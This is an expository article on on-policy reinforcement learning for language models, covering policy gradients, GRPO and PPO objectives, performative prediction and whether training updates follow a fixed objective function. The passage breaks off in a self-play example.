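# On-policy reinforcement learning and training data that depends on the learner

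## On-policy training and what it means to select among models

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that score a system's behaviour and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the scored behaviour comes from the current version of the system being trained. Developers use it to turn a language model that only continues text into one that follows instructions, solves mathematics problems or operates software.

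People who reason about the results of training often describe it as selection, in which training searches a large space of possible models and produces one that scores well. On this view, anyone who knows the scoring rule can ask which models would score well and expect training to find one of them. On-policy training fits this description less easily, because the model's current behaviour determines what gets scored, and those scores shape the model that produces the next round of behaviour. Whether the description still holds depends on what "selection" means and which part of training it refers to.

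### One prompt, four answers

Suppose a language model answers "What is 17 × 24?" correctly a quarter of the time. The training program samples four answers from the model. One is the correct answer, 408, and the other three are wrong. A checker scores the correct answer 1 and the others 0. The program then changes the model slightly to make 408 more likely and the three wrong answers less likely, and samples new answers from the updated model.

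Each part of this has a name. The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, set it out, the situation is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

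π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) × π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × π_θ(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. One complete run, with its situations, actions and rewards, is called a trajectory or rollout. The reward is the score, which can come from a program that checks the answer, as here, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer.

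Expected reward, J(θ), is the average reward the policy earns when it generates its own trajectories:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with x drawn from the prompts and y drawn from π_θ(· | x)

For the single multiplication prompt, J is 0.25. For a real model, training programs estimate this average from samples instead of computing it exactly, and small samples are noisy. If this policy generates four answers, all four are wrong about 32 percent of the time. The policy gradient, the direction in parameter space that raises J fastest, also has to be estimated from samples.

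How strongly an update favours an answer depends on the answer's advantage, which is how much better it did than the policy's average in the same situation. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a common way to estimate the advantage called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO subtracts a baseline, the group's average reward, from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the example the average is 0.25, so the correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. In a group where most answers were correct, the same answer would still have earned a reward of 1, but its advantage would have been smaller.

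The last of the basic quantities measures how far training has moved the policy. KL divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Suppose we classify answers only as right or wrong, and training raises the chance of a right answer from 25 to 90 percent. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.95. The divergence of the old policy from the new is 1.19, so the measure is not symmetric.

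Many training programs subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to discourage the policy from moving far from a fixed starting model, called the reference policy. In *Lecture 10*, from the 2026 course that goes with the textbook, Lambert notes that the program estimates this penalty on the policy's own samples, and that it lowers the reward when the policy puts probability where the reference would put little. The loop of answering, scoring and adjusting can run without the penalty, and the 2026 training recipes for the language models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 leave it out.

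### Where the training data comes from

In supervised training, somebody assembles the examples before training starts. A dataset D might contain the multiplication question together with a worked solution ending in 408. The algorithm minimises the negative log-probability of the recorded answers:

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(y | x)], with x and y both drawn from D

In the supervised loss, θ appears only inside the brackets, so changing the parameters affects how well the model predicts the data but not the data themselves. In the expected reward J(θ), θ appears in the distribution that the answers are sampled from, so changing the parameters changes the answers. Both methods start from a fixed dataset. Under the definitions in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026), supervised fine-tuning needs questions with their responses, while reinforcement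 learning needs only the questions, and the policy generates the responses.

The worked solution in D pushes the model towards 408 even if the model would never have produced it unaided, but an on-policy update can favour only answers the model has sampled. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, explains that because the algorithm influences its own examples, successive samples also depend on one another, and learning can run in cycles or get stuck in a local maximum. A local maximum is a policy that no small change improves, though better ones exist elsewhere.

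On-policy data is generated by the same version of the policy that the algorithm is updating, and all other data is off-policy. Zhao and colleagues count human demonstrations, answers from a stronger teacher model and replayed answers from earlier versions of the learner as off-policy, which makes ordinary supervised fine-tuning off-policy too. They treat this as separate from the older distinction between offline and online learning, which concerns whether new data keeps arriving during training. For example, a laboratory that kept collecting new answers from some other model would be training online but off-policy.

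The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes on-policy methods as discarding their data after each update. But in practice, Lambert reports, programs commonly take one to four gradient steps on a batch before sampling again. After the first step, the policy in training differs slightly from the one that generated the batch (the behaviour policy). The data's staleness is the number of updates since the two last matched. Algorithms such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) correct for the mismatch by weighting each action by how much more or less likely it has become. They also stop rewarding changes beyond a set limit.

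The loss function and the data source are separate choices, so supervised training can also use fresh samples from the learner. Training on data the learner generates creates a feedback loop, whatever the loss function. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a supervised method of this kind, meant to make a model reason correctly at shorter length. At each step, the model produced eight responses per question, a filter kept those that were correct and within 3,500 tokens, and the model trained on them. For comparison, the researchers used the same sampling and filtering to build a fixed dataset large enough for 50 steps, trained the model on it, and repeated this seven times. From tests on a set of mathematics problems, they concluded that fresh data, more than any elaborate objective, made such methods effective. Even the fixed datasets contained the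 model's own recent answers, so the experiment compares fresh data with slightly old data and does not test data from people or other models.

### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Abram Demski, 2019) gives the clearest account of what selection might mean here. Demski was responding to an essay on mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves carry out a search. That essay reserved the word "optimiser" for systems that search through options and score them. Demski thought the word covered two quite different kinds of thing.

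The standard example of selection is a search algorithm such as simulated annealing. The algorithm constructs a candidate, such as a particular setting of a neural network's weights, evaluates it, and tries another. After many rounds, it outputs one. Demski identifies four features of this process. It can directly produce any element of the space it searches. It gets direct feedback on the quality of each element it tries. An element's quality does not depend on earlier choices. Finally, only the final output matters, so bad candidates along the way do no harm beyond the computation used to test them.

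The standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which uses sensors and fins to correct its course. It flies only once, so it can't try one route, see the result and then try another. Each correction affects both how well the flight goes and which corrections are possible later. "Steering" means the same thing and may be a better word for training, because "control" suggests that somebody is in charge.

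Selection and steering require different ways of measuring optimisation. With selection, one can compare the output with an element drawn at random from the space of candidates. A missile steers along a single path, so one has to compare that path with flights that never happened, and the answer depends on how one imagines them. Likewise, if training selects, one can ask how the finished model ranks among the candidates, but if it steers, one also has to know what other courses the run could have taken.

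Demski places gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network by small steps, "solidly" on the selection side. Gradient descent usually works from a small batch of data, so its feedback is imperfect, but Demski does not require perfect feedback for selection. It also moves only to close neighbours of the current candidate. Demski replies that every option remains available in principle, and that a local search merely considers fewer options at any moment. This reply is less convincing than the first, because the options a local search considers depend on where it has already been, and whether it ever reaches a distant candidate depends on the candidates in between.

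The essay uses reinforcement learning as a contrasting example, in which earlier choices can completely change how good later ones are. Demski then sets aside a complication close to on-policy training, in which a search's objective depends on the choices the search itself makes. Demski treats this as a strange case in decision theory that "doesn't seem that interesting for our purposes here". In on-policy training, the data certainly depend on the choices made so far. Whether the objective also depends on them is a separate question, and the two are easy to confuse.

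Demski leaves the distinction between selection and control without a final definition, trying several candidates for the deciding feature and finding a counterexample to each. One candidate is that earlier choices affect later ones. The counterexample is the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a gambler repeatedly picks among slot machines whose odds never change. The gambler's choices don't alter the machines, yet Demski still counts the problem as control because every pull costs or earns real money. Near the end, Demski considers whether selection and control are two ways of analysing a system, and whether some systems, such as a chess program, call for both analyses. A commenter on the essay preferred to drop control and contrast systems that search internally with systems whose behaviour reliably pushes towards some outcome. The four features are still useful, because one can check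 each separately and a process may well have some and lack others.

### The agent and the process that trains it

Reinforcement learning contains two processes that might count as steering. One is the agent acting within an episode, where earlier actions affect later ones. A model that solves the multiplication by rounding 17 up to 20 has to subtract 72 later, and if it forgets, no choice of final token will correct the working. A software agent that deletes a file on its third action no longer has that file for its fourth. The other process is training, which changes the agent between episodes. It replaces the policy that produced these four answers with a slightly different one, which will produce the next four.

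Demski's remark about earlier choices in reinforcement learning most naturally refers to the agent's choices within an episode. The bandit discussion that follows supports this reading, since it treats the bandit problem as the special case of reinforcement learning in which history does not matter, and that history is the gambler's. But Demski also observes that people now often use reinforcement learning offline to produce effective agents, rather than using the learning algorithm itself as the agent. On that view, training is a search that produces a controller. The example of reinforcement learning therefore cannot settle whether training selects or steers.

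In language-model training, one of the two processes can occur without the other. Lambert notes that many programs use a common simplification and treat a complete answer as a single action. Each episode then has only one step, so the agent's action cannot affect later steps. Each update still changes the policy that will generate the next batch. The training data therefore depends on the learner even when tasks are short and environments are simple.

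The question of whether on-policy training is selection concerns the process between episodes, where the candidates are whole policies and the choices are updates. Each of Demski's four features then gives one question to ask about this process.

1. Can training try any candidate policy, or only those that it can reach by small steps from the policy it has now?
2. Does each candidate get direct feedback on its quality, when the rewards attach to a handful of sampled answers and the program draws a new handful after every update?
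3. Does a policy's score depend on which policies came before it, or does the history affect only which policies training goes on to visit?
4. Does only the final policy matter, or do the intermediate ones also count, given that each of them generates the data that produces its successor?

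## Expected reward as a fixed function of the parameters

In the multiplication example, the standard of success stays the same throughout training, even though the model's answers and the rewards it collects change after every update. Writing the score out in full shows that it depends on the policy's own parameters, not on which policies came before it.

For a task with a finite number of possible trajectories, expected reward is a sum:

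J(θ) = Σ_τ P(τ; θ) R(τ)

Here τ is a trajectory, P(τ; θ) is the probability that the policy with parameters θ produces it, and R(τ) is its total reward. The sum includes trajectories that training has never sampled. The probability of a trajectory is itself a product, with s for the situations (usually called states) and a for the actions:

P(τ; θ) = p(s₁) × π_θ(a₁ | s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π_θ(a₂ | s₂) × …

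The factors written p belong to the environment and give the probability of each starting state and of each state that can follow an action. The factors written π_θ belong to the policy.

If the environment and the reward rule stay the same throughout training, θ is the only variable in these formulas, and each θ has exactly one expected reward. Two training runs that reach the same parameters by different routes therefore have the same expected reward, as would a model with those parameters set by hand.

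### Deriving the policy gradient

A given trajectory earns the same reward whichever policy produced it, so changing θ changes only the probabilities in the sum. With ∇ for the vector of derivatives with respect to the parameters:

∇J(θ) = Σ_τ ∇P(τ; θ) R(τ)

A language model has far too many possible trajectories to add up, so a training program has to work from samples. For that, it needs an expression in which each trajectory counts in proportion to its probability. The log-derivative identity provides one. The derivative of log P is ∇P / P, so ∇P = P ∇log P, and therefore:

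∇J(θ) = Σ_τ P(τ; θ) R(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ) = E[R(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ)]

The program can now run the policy many times, multiply each trajectory's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and take the average.

P still contains the environment's factors, which nobody may know. But the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms:

log P(τ; θ) = log p(s₁) + Σ_t log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + Σ_t log p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

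As OpenAI's *Part 3*, an introduction to policy optimisation, explains, the environment does not depend on θ, so the gradients of its terms are zero. Only the policy's own terms remain:

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)]

The environment helps determine which trajectories are sampled and what rewards they receive, but a program can train an agent to use a web browser without a mathematical model of the web.

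There is a further difficulty. Changing θ changes what the policy does in each state, and it also changes which states the policy gets into. For this reason, as Lehmann (2024), in *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, points out, it is not obvious in advance how expected reward depends on θ. One might expect the gradient to include the derivative of the distribution of states, which would be hard to estimate. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that it does not have to:

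∇J(θ) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π_θ(a | s) Q(s, a)

In this formula, d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s in an episode, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards.

The proof starts with the value of a state, which is the average of Q over the policy's actions there. When θ changes, this average changes because both the action probabilities and the Q values change. Q is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, and the environment's transition rule does not contain θ. The change in Q is therefore the average change in the value of the next state, which splits into the same two parts. Repeating the split until the episode ends leaves one term for each state, weighted by how often the policy reaches it. These terms still include the policy's influence on later states, because an action that leads to a high-value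 state has a high Q.

The same formula shows why subtracting a baseline, meaning the same number from every Q in a state, leaves the gradient unchanged. The probabilities of the actions in a state always sum to 1, so their changes sum to zero and the baseline's contribution cancels. The choice of baseline can still make the estimates much more or less noisy. Subtracting the average Q under the policy in that state gives the advantage. Many algorithms make further adjustments, such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation, that can make their updates differ from the gradient of J.

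### A task with two decisions

A small example makes it possible to see the data change while the function stays the same. An agent chooses between two options. If it picks the second, the episode ends with no reward. If it picks the first, it faces the same choice again, and it earns a reward of 1 only by picking the first option both times. The policy has one parameter for each decision, and it picks the first option with probabilities σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₂). The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The expected reward is:

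J(θ) = σ(θ₁) σ(θ₂)

At θ = (0, 0), each probability is one half and J is 0.25. The derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ), so:

∂J/∂θ₁ = σ(θ₁)(1 − σ(θ₁)) σ(θ₂) = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

By symmetry, the other component is also 0.125. The sampling formula gives the same answer, 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, because only the successful trajectory earns a reward, its probability is 0.25, and the gradient of its log-probability is 0.5 in each component.

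Now suppose θ₁ rises to 2 while θ₂ stays at 0.

| | θ = (0, 0) | θ = (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that reach the second decision | 50% | 88% |
| Expected reward J | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| ∂J/∂θ₁ | 0.125 | 0.052 |
| ∂J/∂θ₂ | 0.125 | 0.220 |

Now 88 percent of episodes reach the second decision, so the same number of runs gives more information about θ₂. But J is still σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), and its surface is the same as before training. The policy has moved to another point on that surface, where the slopes are different.

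The example also shows how the gradient includes the parameters' effect on the distribution of states. Raising θ₁ makes the second decision more common. At θ = (0, 0), picking the first option at the first decision has a Q of 0.5, because it leads to a second decision that succeeds half the time, and picking the other option has a Q of 0. The derivative of σ(θ₁) is 0.25, so the gradient with respect to θ₁ is 0.25 × (0.5 − 0), which is again 0.125, and this calculation doesn't require differentiating the distribution of states.

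Runs on a fixed surface can still end in different places. If both parameters start far below zero, success is so rare that the gradient is almost zero and learning is very slow. Sutton and colleagues proved that a version of the method, with suitably shrinking steps and an accurate enough estimate of Q, converges to a point where the gradient is zero. A more complicated surface can have many such points, and the theorem does not determine which one a run will reach.

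### Models that change the data used to judge them

Supervised learning has a version of the same problem. A bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a high interest rate, and the high rate makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of situation a general theory. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ, and define the performative risk as the model's average loss on those data:

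PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

In performative prediction, as in expected reward, θ affects the distribution over which the average is taken. Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is a case of performative prediction in which the data are trajectories.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss on the data that it itself gives rise to, so that retraining on those data would return the same model. These sound alike, but Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that they can differ. Each coin carries a visible label X, either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that it will land heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the label's own effect and ε is how strongly the coin responds to the prediction. With squared error as the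 loss, the solutions are:

stable: θ = μ / (1 − ε)  optimal: θ = μ / (1 − 2ε)

When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the stable model has θ = 0.267. For coins labelled +1, it gives heads a probability of 77 percent, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal model has θ = 0.4. It gives heads a probability of 90 percent, although heads comes up only 80 percent of the time. Its average loss is still lower, at 0.170 against 0.179, because its exaggerated predictions make the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

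Repeated retraining finds the stable model. Starting from θ = 0 and fitting the best model to each new batch of data gives 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625, and so on towards 0.267. It never reaches the optimal model, θ = 0.4, because that model has a higher loss (0.197) than the stable model on the stable model's data. The optimal model's loss falls to 0.170 only after the coins have responded to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, call improvement on the current data "learning" and a move to more favourable data "steering". Their use of "steering" is narrower than the one in the contrast between selection and steering.

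The gradient of the performative risk shows what retraining leaves out. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, split it into two terms. In simplified notation, with p(Z; θ) for the probability of the data under D(θ):

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(Z; θ) + ℓ(Z; θ) ∇log p(Z; θ)]

The first term gives the change in the loss with the data held fixed. The second accounts for the change in the data and comes from the same log-derivative identity as the policy gradient. Repeated gradient descent, which takes one step on fresh data in each round, uses only the first term. At the stable model in the coin example, the first term is zero and the second is −0.133, so a method that used both would keep raising θ.

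This applies to reinforcement learning with the negative of the reward as the loss. The reward of a given trajectory does not depend on θ, so the first term disappears. The whole policy gradient comes from the second term, which repeated retraining omits. Both procedures collect new data after each update, but only the policy gradient accounts for how the update will change the data.

The second term is also easier to use in reinforcement learning. A bank doesn't know how applicants will respond to a new model, so it has to estimate D(θ) first. A training program can compute the policy's probabilities exactly, and the environment's unknown probabilities drop out of the calculation.

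Most of the guarantees in this theory concern stable models. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Without such conditions, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts ½ or more and 1 if it predicts less. Retraining then alternates forever between predicting 1 and predicting 0, with the maximum loss of 1 each time. Predicting ½ would give a loss of 0.25. Even here, each prediction has one fixed performative risk, and the data change only because the model does.

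Kehrenberg and colleagues report that finding the optimal model is usually much harder, because it requires exploring how the data respond to many models or building a good model of that response. Later work relaxes the convexity assumption but guarantees only an approximately stable solution. Evidence from practice is also limited. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset built by deploying a series of models in the real world and recording the responses. Most experiments instead add an invented response to an existing dataset. The convergence results may not hold for language models, whose losses are not convex, but the distinction between the two terms of the gradient does not depend on convexity.

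### When the score does depend on history

In the basic theory of performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as the environment reacting to each model "as if it were the first model deployed". This assumption makes performative risk a function of θ alone, just as a fixed environment and reward rule do for J, even though the data depend on the learner in both cases.

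The score can depend on history only if something outside the parameters retains the effects of the past. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a "stateful" version of the theory, due to Brown and colleagues, in which the new distribution depends on both the deployed model and the previous distribution. For example, loan applicants may be able to change their finances only a little each year. A bank that has just adopted a model will then see different applicants from a bank that has used the same model for a decade. But if the applicants eventually reach the same distribution regardless of where they started, the model's long-run score is still a function of its parameters.

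Reinforcement learning would have this kind of memory if an environment kept the files that an agent left in earlier episodes, or if developers retrained the reward model on the policy's latest answers. The same policy could then score differently at different times.

An environment can also depend on the current policy but not on earlier ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention work by Mandal and colleagues on reinforcement learning in which the environment's transition probabilities change with the deployed policy. The environment's terms then contain θ, so they no longer drop out of the derivation, and the ordinary policy gradient omits part of the gradient of expected reward. But if the environment depends only on the current policy, each policy still has a single expected reward.

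The multiplication task has none of these complications. The checker never changes and every attempt starts afresh, so a policy that answers 408 nine times out of ten scores 0.9, regardless of what earlier policies scored.

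## Updates that follow no fixed function

Even when expected reward is a fixed function of the parameters, training may not follow its gradient. The update rules in common use differ from the policy gradient, usually because they drop or add a factor to make the estimates less noisy. Some of these rules follow the gradient of a different function, and others do not follow the gradient of any function.

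### The test for a gradient

A function of two parameters can be pictured as a landscape, with the gradient giving its slopes to the east and to the north. The two slopes have to fit together. The rate at which the eastward slope changes as one walks north must equal the rate at which the northward slope changes as one walks east, because both are the same second derivative taken in a different order. An update with components F₁ and F₂ can therefore be a gradient only if its cross-derivatives agree:

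∂F₁/∂θ₂ = ∂F₂/∂θ₁

With more parameters, every pair of them has to pass the test. *Drifting Fields are not Conservative* (2026) includes a short proof of the converse, that any smooth update passing the test everywhere is the gradient of some function.

In the two-decision task, where expected reward is σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂), both cross-derivatives of the policy gradient are σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). At θ = (0, 0), for example, each is 0.0625. Because the two are equal for every θ, the update passes the test for following a fixed function.

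### A missing discount

Many reinforcement learning algorithms discount future rewards. A reward that arrives t steps later counts for only γᵗ of its value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The gradient of the discounted expected reward is:

∇J_γ(θ) = E[Σ_t γᵗ Q_γ(s_t, a_t) ∇log π_θ(a_t | s_t)]

The discount enters this formula twice. Q_γ discounts the rewards that follow an action, and the factor γᵗ gives later decisions less weight. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2020) examined the eight policy gradient algorithms in a popular code library. All eight kept the first discount and omitted the second, and only one of the accompanying papers mentioned the omission.

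The main theorem, which the authors kept when they corrected and clarified the paper in October 2026, is that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. Their counterexample is the two-decision task, where the update without the outer factor is:

F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂)  F₂ = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

F₁ contains γ because the reward comes one step after the first decision. F₂ has no γ because the reward follows the second decision immediately, and the program omits the discount for that decision coming one step late. The cross-derivatives are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), so they differ by (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). At θ = (0, 0) with γ = 0.9, they are 0.05625 and 0.0625, a gap of 0.00625. The gap is positive at every θ whenever γ is below 1, so no function has this update as its gradient, even in a small region.

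Adding up the slope of a landscape along a route gives the change in height between the route's ends, so two routes with the same ends must give the same total. Going from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the update adds up to 0.507 if θ₁ rises first and then θ₂, but to 0.492 if θ₂ rises first. These totals differ, so the update is not the slope of any landscape.

An update that fails the test can still be useful. In this example both components are positive everywhere, as they are in the true gradient, so the update keeps raising the chance of success. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (Nota, 2022) proves that the update differs from the undiscounted policy gradient by at most a constant times 1 − γ. If γ rises towards 1 quickly enough as the step size shrinks, the usual guarantees for gradient ascent on undiscounted reward hold again.

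With γ held fixed, these updates can fail badly. In Nota and Thomas's second example, the agent makes two decisions that matter, and a single parameter sets the probability p of choosing the first option at both. The first option earns 1 at the first decision and −2 at the second, followed by a reward of 100. The second option earns −1 at the first decision and 2 at the second, followed by a reward of −100. An agent that always chooses the first option therefore collects 99 in total, and one that always chooses the second collects −99.

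When γ is 0, the update credits each decision only with its immediate reward. The first decision pushes the parameter up by 2p(1 − p), and the second pushes it down by 4p(1 − p). The sum, −2p(1 − p), is negative for every p between 0 and 1, so exact updates drive p towards 0. The undiscounted return approaches −99 and the discounted return approaches −1, the lowest possible value of each. With the outer factor in place, the second decision would have a weight of 0 and p would rise.

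Unlike the update in the first example, this one follows the gradient of a fixed function. With only one parameter, there are no cross-derivatives that could differ, and −2p(1 − p) is the gradient of −2p. The run climbs this function, which falls as the reward rises. An update can therefore follow a fixed function without improving at the task, or improve without following one. The example uses γ = 0 to keep the arithmetic short, but Nota and Thomas report that long tasks allow similar examples with γ at 0.99 or higher.

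Leaving out the missing factor changes nothing in a one-step episode, where t is always 0 and the factor is 1, or in any task with γ = 1. The theorem therefore doesn't affect language-model training that treats a complete answer as a single action. It also assumes fresh data, exact values of Q and plain gradient steps, which leaves open what happens with the more elaborate objectives that language-model developers use.

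### The objectives of PPO and GRPO

PPO and GRPO correct for the gap between the policy in training, π_θ, and the behaviour policy, π_φ, with an importance ratio for each token:

ρ_l = π_θ(y_l | x, y_<l) / π_φ(y_l | x, y_<l)

Here y_l is the token at position l and y_<l is the text before it. With A for the advantage, PPO maximises the average of this term over the sampled tokens:

min(ρ_l A, clip(ρ_l, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

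The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. With ε = 0.2, the term for a token with a positive advantage grows until the token is 1.2 times as likely as when it was sampled. Above that ratio the term is constant, so its gradient is zero. For a negative advantage, the gradient is zero below a ratio of 0.8. If a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the update can still correct it.

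PPO usually relies on a second network to estimate the advantage, whereas GRPO computes it from the rewards of the group. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, write the GRPO objective for a group of G answers as:

L(θ; φ) = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_l [min(ρ_{i,l} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,l}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_{i,l}]

|y_i| is the length of answer i in tokens, D is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and β sets the weight of that penalty.

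The behaviour policy affects this objective in three ways. It determines which answers are in the group, it supplies the denominators of the ratios, and through the answers' rewards it sets the mean and standard deviation behind the advantages. While φ stays put, the expected value of L is an ordinary function of θ, and the program follows its gradient. When the program next samples, φ moves to the current parameters and the function changes. (If φ lags too far behind, training can collapse.)

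A program that draws new samples before every step has θ = φ each time, so it takes one step on each of a long series of functions. Song and colleagues write that this on-policy update "need not be the gradient of a fixed scalar objective". The value of L cannot be such an objective, because just after sampling, every ratio is 1 and the advantages in a group sum to zero. Ignoring the KL penalty, L is then 0 for every policy, good or bad, and only its gradient is informative.

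### Normalised rewards and the arcsine

For right-or-wrong tasks, a simplified GRPO does climb a fixed function. Suppose a prompt has success rate p and each answer earns 1 or 0. The standard deviation of the reward is then √(p(1 − p)). In a very large group, the sample mean and standard deviation match their true values. Without clipping, the KL penalty or the division by length, the expected update is:

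∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇[2·arcsin(√p)]

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, and Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, both derive this result. The function increases with p, so for a single prompt, the policy that maximizes it also maximizes the success rate. Across many prompts, the value of a gain depends on the prompt's current success rate. Raising one prompt's success rate from 1 to 2 percent adds 0.083 to the total, while raising another's from 50 to 51 percent adds 0.020, even though both changes increase the average success rate by the same amount.

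Davis and Recht give a formula showing that each group size has its own fixed function, though only large groups give the arcsine. For groups of four, as in the multiplication example, the function's slope is between 1.62 and 1.73 at every success rate p, so that version of GRPO does almost the same as maximising p. Davis and Recht also show that training only on the correct answers in a sample, and averaging over the number of correct answers, comes close to maximising log p. They see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the success rate itself.

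The result requires rewards with two levels, because the success rate then determines the standard deviation. With partial credit, policies with the same average reward can have different standard deviations. A policy that always earns half marks and one that earns full marks half the time both average 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0 and 0.5. Patel, Wang and Dhillon (2026) report in *ODRPO* that GRPO fails the cross-derivative test once rewards have more than two levels, as when a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. Their method turns the grade into a series of yes-or-no questions (is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on) and normalises each one separately. The update then follows the gradient of a fixed function, a sum of arcsines. Their best variant raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 0.469 to 0.481, but the gain may not come from restoring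 a fixed function, because the method also limits the damage from erratic grades.

Dividing by length causes a separate problem. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, studied updates that subtract a shared average reward and divide each answer's contribution by its length. Such an update is generally not a gradient, and it can lower the success rate. In one example, a policy gives a wrong 100-step answer 10 percent of the time, a correct one-step answer 10 percent of the time, and a correct 100-step answer 80 percent of the time. The short answer's contribution has a hundred times the weight of the others, and it gains probability mostly at the expense of the long correct answer. The update pushes the wrong answer down less than the long correct one, and the wrong answer ends up with a larger share than before.

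For this policy, the reversal occurs only if the long answers are at least 33 times as long as the short one. In a small simulated task that Schwab built to show the effect, average reward first fell from 0.855 to about 0.850 but later rose to 0.971, compared with 0.955 for the same training without the division.

### Scores that move during training

In the cases so far, the reward for a given answer has stayed the same. Developers can also change what earns reward during training, so the same answer may later get a different score.

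A reward model trained on judgements of early answers may score later ones inaccurately, so developers may collect new judgements and retrain it. For example, a reward model might give 0.9 to answers written in a confident tone. The policy learns the tone, and human raters find many of its answers wrong. The retrained reward model then gives the same answers 0.4, so the policy's score falls even though its parameters haven't changed.

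The effect of history here depends on how the reward model is retrained. If developers always trained it from scratch on the current policy's answers, and always got the same result for the same policy, each policy would still have one score. The usual update would then leave out the policy's effect on the reward model, as repeated retraining does in performative prediction. If developers keep old judgements or start from the previous reward model, the same policy can get different scores in two runs that reached it by different routes.

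Training that chooses tasks by success rate often still maximises a fixed function. The developers of Kimi 1.5 sampled each prompt in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the policy's success rate on that prompt, so harder prompts came up more often. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, combined with GRPO's normalisation in large groups, this amounts to maximising arcsin(√p) + √(p(1 − p)) on each prompt. The mix of prompts changes as the policy improves, but the current policy determines it. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) works in the other direction, adjusting its sampling rule so that the implied function is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

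A curriculum makes updates depend on a run's history when it relies on old information. Suppose a program permanently removes a prompt once the policy solves it 90 percent of the time. One run reaches that rate and later falls to 60 percent, while another arrives at the same parameters without ever reaching it. Only the second run still trains on the prompt.

Self-play, in which a policy trains against a copy of itself, can go round in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win be worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and let the policy's two parameters be r and p, the probabilities of rock and paper. Scissors gets the rest, s = 1 − r − p. Against an opponent with the same probabilities, rock earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s and scissors earns p − r. Raising r takes probability from scissors, so its effect on the payoff is the difference between rock's earnings and scissors' earnings.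 The update, with the opponent held still while the program computes it, is:

F_r = 1 − 3p  F_p = 3r − 1

The cross-derivatives are −3 and 3, so they could hardly disagree more. With very small steps, the policy circles the point where all three probabilities are one third and never gets any closer. One such circle passes through these policies:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
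| Quarter of the way round | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Halfway | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Three quarters | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

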